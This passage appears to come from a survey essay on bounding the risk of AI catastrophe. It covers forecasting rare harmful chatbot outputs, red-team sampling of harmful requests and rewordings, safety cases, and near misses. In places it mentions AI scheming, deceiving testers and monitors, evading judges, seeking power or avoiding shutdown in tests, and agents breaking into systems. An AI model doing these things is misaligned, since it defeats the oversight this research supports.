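The model is also hard to reconcile with older cyber events. It predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but a separate list of cyber catastrophes contains nine such events in the 28 years from 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses on that list came before 2005. Leaving out those years may be reasonable, but it is a decision about which years to pool. Even without them, three such events remain in about 21 years, or one every seven years, four times the predicted rate. A log-normal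 distribution fitted Henderson and colleagues' data slightly better than the power law, but not significantly.

Some models of cyber incidents assume a log-normal distribution from the start. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes one for the cost of each incident and acknowledges that it "understates the extreme tail". This makes it a poor basis for a pessimistic bound, though it could be reasonable for a company planning for ordinary breaches.

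For AI itself, the available data don't measure losses in a usable way. *RiskNet* (2026) found a heavy tail in the number of news reports that each of 54,386 AI incidents received, but a chatbot's offensive joke could get more coverage than a costly fraud. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of harm, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. An incident rated 4 may be much more than twice as bad as one rated 2, so fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the ratings would be meaningless.

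*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed". It points to the growth in losses between two cases. The first was a 2022 dispute over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot had invented. In the second, a 2025 lawsuit against Google, a solar company claimed that false statements in AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. These cases suggest that single losses are getting larger, but two cases are too few to show whether losses are heavy-tailed.

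In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive a heavy tail from theory. In his model, an AI system is safe until some quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, passes a critical value. Losses then jump, and he argues that they follow a generalised Pareto distribution. But he uses no data, and the result depends on assuming a suitable distribution for that quantity. The proof also requires the distance beyond the critical value to shrink towards zero as losses grow, but then uses a formula in which that distance increases.

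Until better data exist, Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests borrowing distributions from comparable processes. His example is a supply chain, where records of human performance may be a fair guide. For catastrophes, the answer depends heavily on which record the analyst borrows. Keeping the threshold and scale at 100 deaths gives the following results:

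| Record supplying ξ | ξ | Chance of more than a million deaths, given more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 0.71 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Cyber events | 1.35 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Wars | 1.50 | 1 in 600 |
| Epidemics | 1.62 | 1 in 400 |

Climate disasters would give yet another answer. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) found heavy tails for both economic losses and deaths, but a finite expected number of deaths. None of these records is obviously a better guide to AI than the others, and the table still doesn't show how often an AI disaster would kill more than 100 people.

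None of this work supports an estimate of the frequency or size of AI catastrophes. Researchers can apply extreme value theory to a model's outputs, because they can generate as many as they need, but this doesn't show how much damage an output would cause. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts haven't imagined many of the possible AI catastrophes. It also warns against the "Lucretius problem", Taleb's name for assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. A heavy-tailed curve allows for larger versions of familiar disasters, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of a new kind.

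## Can rare model outputs be forecast from a small test?

A developer can apply extreme value theory to a chatbot's replies by measuring how close each test prompt came to producing a bad reply. The developer can then use the near misses to forecast how often bad replies will occur, even if the test produced none.

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 100 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. By the rule of three, this result rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on another. One of the 100 requests might produce such instructions once in 50 attempts and another once in a billion, but the test would record both as passes. The two requests differ in their elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows a given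 behaviour.

A tester can estimate how often a model answers a query badly by sampling many answers to it and counting the bad ones. If the tester only cares about one exact sentence, they can calculate its probability without sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the chance that the model would write it.

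### Fitting a line to the near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast what would happen in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, and 50% gives 0.37. They keep only the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should score above the highest and about one in 100 above the tenth highest. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, called the survival probability, they fit the straight line

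log S = aψ + b.

In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S, the fraction of queries above a given score, to 1/n gives a forecast of −(log n + b)/a for the highest score, which is then converted back into a probability.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

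| Number of queries | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. A line through the plain logarithms would reach 100% at 100,000 queries and keep rising.

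The forecast is sensitive to the top few scores. If the 1-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 3,000.

Using a straight line means assuming that the tail of the scores has a shape parameter of zero, in the terms of extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with the smooth improvement of language models during training, and they suggest that future work test which type of tail fits each case.

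### Three kinds of forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If 30,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 1 in 10,000 and no query is above the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 95%.

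For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing. They tested the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They forecast worst-query risk from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared each forecast with the result for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly used the shortcut, measuring the probability of one harmful sentence per question or of a key word in that sentence.

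They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. They measured errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Average log error, line | Average log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
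| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 5,000) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (a factor of 20) | 2.5 (a factor of 300) |

The line did better each time, but its typical error was still large, at a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Given the average error, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The average log error fell from 2.0 for tests of 100 queries to 1.3 for tests of 1,000.

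The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk, but it is still too low too often to be used as an upper bound.

Two other experiments were closer to real use. In one, researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any reply containing the key word. The average log error was only 0.17, though sampling can only detect fairly high probabilities, which leaves less room for error. When the riskiest prompt's probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

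In the other experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When they scored the model on sets of ten questions instead, the two methods were about equally accurate.

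These are early results, from February 2025, on models that Anthropic has since replaced. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries but could not run enough queries to check. In a related experiment, their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

### A less favourable test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the worst-query forecast on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

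This test was harsh because each forecast used only 44 prompts, less than half of Jones and colleagues' smallest test, and the factors describe each model's worst case. But most of the errors were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts had usually been too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain the difference. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to raise the forecast. If the tail bends instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The forecast can be far too low if the test happens to contain none of a rare, risky kind of prompt, because a line through the other scores can't predict those prompts' scores. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works very well on the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of a million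 would contain about 100.

In further checks with larger tests, most of the other scores gave forecasts that were too high. For a score based on the probability of a harmful word, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the tail can't tell whether a forecast is likely to be too high or too low.

They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of about 3. They warn that this training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply.

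### Sampling from a less safe model

The shortcut that Jones and colleagues relied on covers only one wording of a harmful answer, while sampling covers them all but takes much longer. If the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain no harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get around this with importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. The estimate from k answers x₁ to xₖ is

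(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 if a judge (another language model) rates the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model would write the answer with probability p, and the altered model with probability q. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write therefore counts for only a thousandth as much.

For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those 50. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

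Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query and found that their method reached similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The check is weakest for the rarest harmful answers. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The comparison also left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers.

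The method can also fail without warning when the altered model seldom writes some of the harmful answers that the original would write, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes. Suppose these answers make up half of the original's 1-in-10,000 risk, but the altered model writes one only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 will almost always miss them, and the estimate will be half the true value. If one does turn up, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping the altered model close to the original.

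### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any trick to get around their safety training. For each request, they compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
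| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, the judge's false positives matter. If it wrongly rated one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo's result of 17.9% suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than that, because an error rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced a higher figure. But the judge may make more mistakes on the other models' answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges like this one are fallible.

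Small changes in wording had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

They then used their estimates to predict the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

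1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 new queries will. They tested this on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy, because they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both sets, and the set being predicted was only about twice the size of the set used to predict it. Unlike Jones and colleagues' line, this formula gives a risk of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the test.

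The two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities and the line to extrapolate from them to a larger deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests a similar combination using its own estimates.

### Newer models

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need Angell and colleagues' altered copy. It periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look more likely to become harmful.

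In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs using only prompts and replies, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long reply is 1 in 1,000. At each stage they generate new prompts similar to the ones that produced long enough replies, so they don't have to wait for a 1-in-1,000 event. They could estimate some probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations.

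For the two commercial models, the researchers measured only excessively long replies, which waste money but are not dangerous. They built their prompts by converting random numbers into token sequences, and they say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

OpenAI's approach is closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company has a new model write the next reply in past conversations. In tests on GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The Daily Pac's blog post *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with some errors of about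 a factor of ten. But this method counts failures directly, and Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when failures are very rare. None of these three studies tests Jones and colleagues' line on a newer commercial model.

### From a forecast to a pessimistic bound

Jones and colleagues leave intervals around their forecasts to future work. An analyst could add a safety margin based on past errors. Multiplying each worst-query forecast by ten would have been enough in at least 72% of Jones and colleagues' cases. The same margin would have been too small for nine of Schwarzer and Niekum's eleven models, at least at the deployment sizes where the forecasts did worst.

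A margin based on past errors also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small trial release will be representative for many risks, but they note that people may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt. An attacker who tries 25 wordings and keeps the best one is not sending a random sample of queries. In Angell and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 100 attempts per request got a harmful answer for 11% of requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewording. A pessimistic bound for determined attackers should therefore start from the most effective prompts that testers can find, though attackers may find better ones.

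The judge can also miss harmful answers, which makes the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't detect at all.

Even a perfect forecast of how often a model gives harmful answers would not show how often harm follows. Angell and colleagues' requests include one for help posting fake reviews of a rival bar, and many of Jones and colleagues' target sentences name only one ingredient or technique. For a catastrophe, someone would have to act on the answer and succeed, and these studies measure neither probability. Without an assumption about those probabilities, the only safe upper limit for each is 100%, so a forecast of ten dangerous answers a day would give an upper bound of ten disasters a day.

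## What can be bounded when the catastrophe has never happened?

Without data or assumptions, the only bounds on the probability of an event are 0% and 100%. With no trials, the equation behind the rule of three likewise excludes no failure rate. Analysts have tried to narrow the range using humanity's record of survival, the steps a catastrophe would require, near misses and theoretical arguments for safety. Each method relies on assumptions that are harder to defend for AI than for the natural or engineered hazards it was developed for.

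### Survival so far

Human extinction has never happened, but our species has had a long time in which it could have. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to limit the annual risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years

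e^(−μt).

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as almost impossible. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, and they think the true rate is probably lower. The rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 67,000. Starting the record 2 million years ago, when the genus *Homo* emerged, lowers the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

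Extinct species can't study their own record, so if science takes a very long time to develop, any scientists will find that their species has survived a long time, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their bounds.

In the simplest model, a species becomes capable of science through a single chance event that is equally likely in every year. However unlikely that event is, the upper bounds rise by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reach science must do so early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. The species that reached science anyway would have taken about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a much shorter record of survival than ours, which is at least 200,000 years long.

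The bias can be severe if science takes a fixed time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, we could learn nothing from our first 195,000 years of survival. Using only the remaining 5,000 years would raise the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. Two other models, in which science becomes more likely over time or needs several steps, give similar results if it is almost impossible for science to develop early.

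Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed schedule implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. They also check their bounds against other species, whose extinctions we can observe. The highest estimate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000, which is well within the bounds based on 200,000 years.

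The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, his estimate would imply an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the highest natural bound.

AI risk is unlikely to have stayed constant either, because developers keep making systems more capable and giving them more freedom to act. When the hazard changes, the method still works but limits only the average over the whole period. Suppose the hazard from AI has doubled every year for ten years. Ten years without a catastrophe would then rule out only probabilities above 78% for the latest year, compared with 26% for a constant hazard, and the limit for next year would be 95%. Extending the record further back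 would hardly help, because the earlier years had so little risk.

### A chain of steps

A catastrophe would probably need several things to go wrong, and it may be easier to estimate the chance of each one than the chance of all of them happening together. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a chain in which an AI system has harmful effects in the real world, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe and people cannot recover. They argue that every link needs its own evidence, since showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could cause extinction. They do not estimate the probability of extinction.

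An analyst who did want a number might multiply the probabilities of the steps. If three steps each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Without assuming independence, the chance that n steps all happen is at least

max(0, Σp − (n − 1))

and at most min p, where Σp is the sum of the steps' probabilities and min p is the smallest of them. In the example, Σp is 0.9 and n − 1 is 2, so the lower bound is 0%. The upper bound is 30%. The chance is 0% if two of the steps never happen together, and 30% if all three have the same cause and always happen together.

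The steps leading to an AI catastrophe seem likely to share causes. For example, a model that can deceive the people testing it can probably also deceive the people monitoring it later. In that case, multiplying the steps' probabilities makes a long chain look safer than it is. Six steps with a 50% chance each have a 1.6% chance of all happening if they are independent, but the chance could be as high as 50% if they are not. A seventh such step would halve the 1.6% estimate but leave the 50% upper bound unchanged.

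The same problem affects layers of protection. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent. If a single weakness defeats all three, they could fail together as often as 1% of the time.

An analyst can avoid assuming independence by estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have already happened. The product of these conditional probabilities is the exact chance of the whole chain, but each one is harder to estimate because it describes a world in which things have already gone wrong. If a chain has three steps and each conditional probability is between 20% and 60%, the chance of the whole chain is between 0.8% and 22%.

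Engineers can usually estimate a system's risk from the known failure rates of its parts, such as the generators, transformers and breakers in a power grid. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that neural networks do not divide into parts like these, and that an AI system may fail in ways missing from the engineers' diagrams. Where there is no history, they recommend placing each likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of choosing a precise figure. But multiplying the likelihoods of several steps quickly widens the range. If three steps each have a band that spans a factor of ten, the product spans a factor of 1,000.

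### Dividing up a risk limit

A catastrophe could also happen in several ways. The chance that at least one of them occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. This rule, called the union bound, holds whether or not the events are independent, so safety engineers can use it to divide an overall limit among sources of harm.

They do this within a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people.

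The draft's goal is to keep the chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues divide this limit as follows, where "scheming" means the agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions.

| Source of harm | Limit over three months |
|---|---|
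| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Barrett and colleagues assign every scenario to exactly one branch so that they can add the limits. This is stricter than the union bound requires. If a scenario belonged to two branches, the sum would count it twice and overstate the risk, but it would still be a valid upper limit. Leaving out a scenario is more serious, because the total then places no limit on that scenario's risk.

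The total also holds only if each branch stays within its limit, and the draft contains no evidence that any of them does. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge they have not derived the 1-in-10,000 target, and they leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. For scheming, they say the 1-in-40,000 figure still needs justification. They present the draft as a basis for deciding whether to fund more work, and do not claim the agent is safe to use.

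Testing alone could hardly supply the missing evidence. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1 in 40,000 would require 120,000 independent three-month deployments without unacceptable harm, which would take a single company 30,000 years. The limits are therefore best read as a budget for what the evidence for each branch would have to establish.

### Counting near misses

Reactor cores rarely suffer severe damage, so nuclear regulators study events that could have led to it. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes a programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysts search plants' reports for "precursors", such as the loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. They then calculate the chance that each precursor would have ended in core damage, using an event tree,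 a diagram of how the remaining safeguards could work or fail.

The basic calculation is

accident rate = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss escalates.

If 100 reactors have ten near misses a year between them, and each near miss has a 1-in-10,000 chance of escalating, the expected rate is 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. In practice the chance differs between near misses, so analysts add up the individual chances.

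For 1969 to 1979, the analysts found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports and estimated a rate of 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000. Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protective features, and fewer linked failures.

The number of near misses can be a poor guide to the total risk. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An analyst who missed only those two would have counted almost all the precursors but captured only about a third of the risk.

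The nuclear record is unusually thorough. The law requires plants to report potentially significant events, inspectors work at every site, and penalties for hiding an event are severe. Even so, in 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them.

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests, so analysts can now count at least some near misses for AI. They have no agreed way to estimate the chance that a near miss would escalate into a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten such breaches a year. If each has a 1 in 10 million chance of escalating, the annual risk of catastrophe is one in a million. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the annual risk is about 1%. Finding another ten breaches a year would roughly double both figures, but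 the higher would still be about 10,000 times the lower.

Experience with breaches helps only a little, because ten breaches without a catastrophe would rule out only escalation chances above 26%. The calculation also omits catastrophes that would occur without a recognisable near miss, so an upper bound needs a separate allowance for those.

### When the argument for safety is wrong

A developer might offer a theoretical argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the probability in such an argument is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, we also have to consider the possibility that it is flawed:

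P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Epidemiologists use the same identity to combine tested and untested people. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If we assume nothing about the risk when the argument is flawed, the overall risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

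Most scientific arguments probably have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Most were rounding or copying errors that would rarely overturn a conclusion.

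They suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by looking separately at the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, there is about a 1.2% chance that at least one of them fails.

One test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 10^−40 at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that as the overall probability. If the argument had even a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the 10^−40 would contribute almost nothing to the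 overall probability.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* recounts one argument for the collider's safety, that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in nature. This is a survival argument like the one about human extinction. The assumption of a constant hazard is easier to defend here, because the laws of physics have not changed, but the natural collisions still have to resemble the artificial ones closely enough. In the journal version of their paper, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) conclude that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates, though a risk can be far larger than 10^−40 and still be tiny.

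One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a case in which this reply would fail. Bob has a one-in-many-millions chance of winning a lottery, by our calculation. The calculation may be wrong because the lottery is rigged, but we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance stays the same. A possible flaw therefore raises the estimate only if we would consider the event more likely without the argument, and people disagree about whether we should in the case of AI.

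Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that no argument can ever be certain, so some risk will always remain. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces that risk. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both rely on the same mistaken theory, that chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

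The chance that an argument is flawed can undermine even a modest safety claim. Suppose the robot company had a finished argument that the chance of harm from scheming is below 1 in 40,000, but there was a 1% chance that the argument was flawed and a 1% chance of harm if it was. The possible flaw would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, which is as much as the company allows for all sources of harm combined.

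### Are such estimates too unreliable for policy?

An argument can't be used to estimate how likely catastrophe is if the argument itself is flawed, so that probability is usually a guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI consist mostly of such guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates.

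Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support such an estimate. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or how governments respond to it. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

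We can't use track records to decide which forecasters to trust about rare risks, because a habit of overestimating those risks is almost impossible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it accurately, while the other never reports less than 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common method. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

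Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and say such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

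*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against waiting for better probabilities. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to draw on. When a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough, contested estimates. The comparison is limited because the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, while there has been no earlier AI catastrophe to examine. But governments still have to choose whether to regulate AI, even without a good estimate.

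In a comment below the essay, a reader points out a more serious problem. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would make extinction more likely. The reader also asks why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't lower the pessimistic bound. Their evidence is an equally good reason to reject a single figure such as 10% or a figure of zero.

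### Listing the routes to disaster and to survival

In a commentary on work by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, proposes a way to get both a lower and an upper bound on the risk. Most estimates start with ways AI could destroy humanity. The analyst will probably overlook some of them, so the total is a lower bound.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with ways in which humanity could survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or society could ban the research. If very powerful systems do arrive, they might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster requires all four of these "survival stories" to fail. Suppose the chance that the first fails is 50%, and the chances that the others fail, given that the earlier ones have failed, are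 60%, 70% and 80%. The probability of disaster is then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 16.8%.

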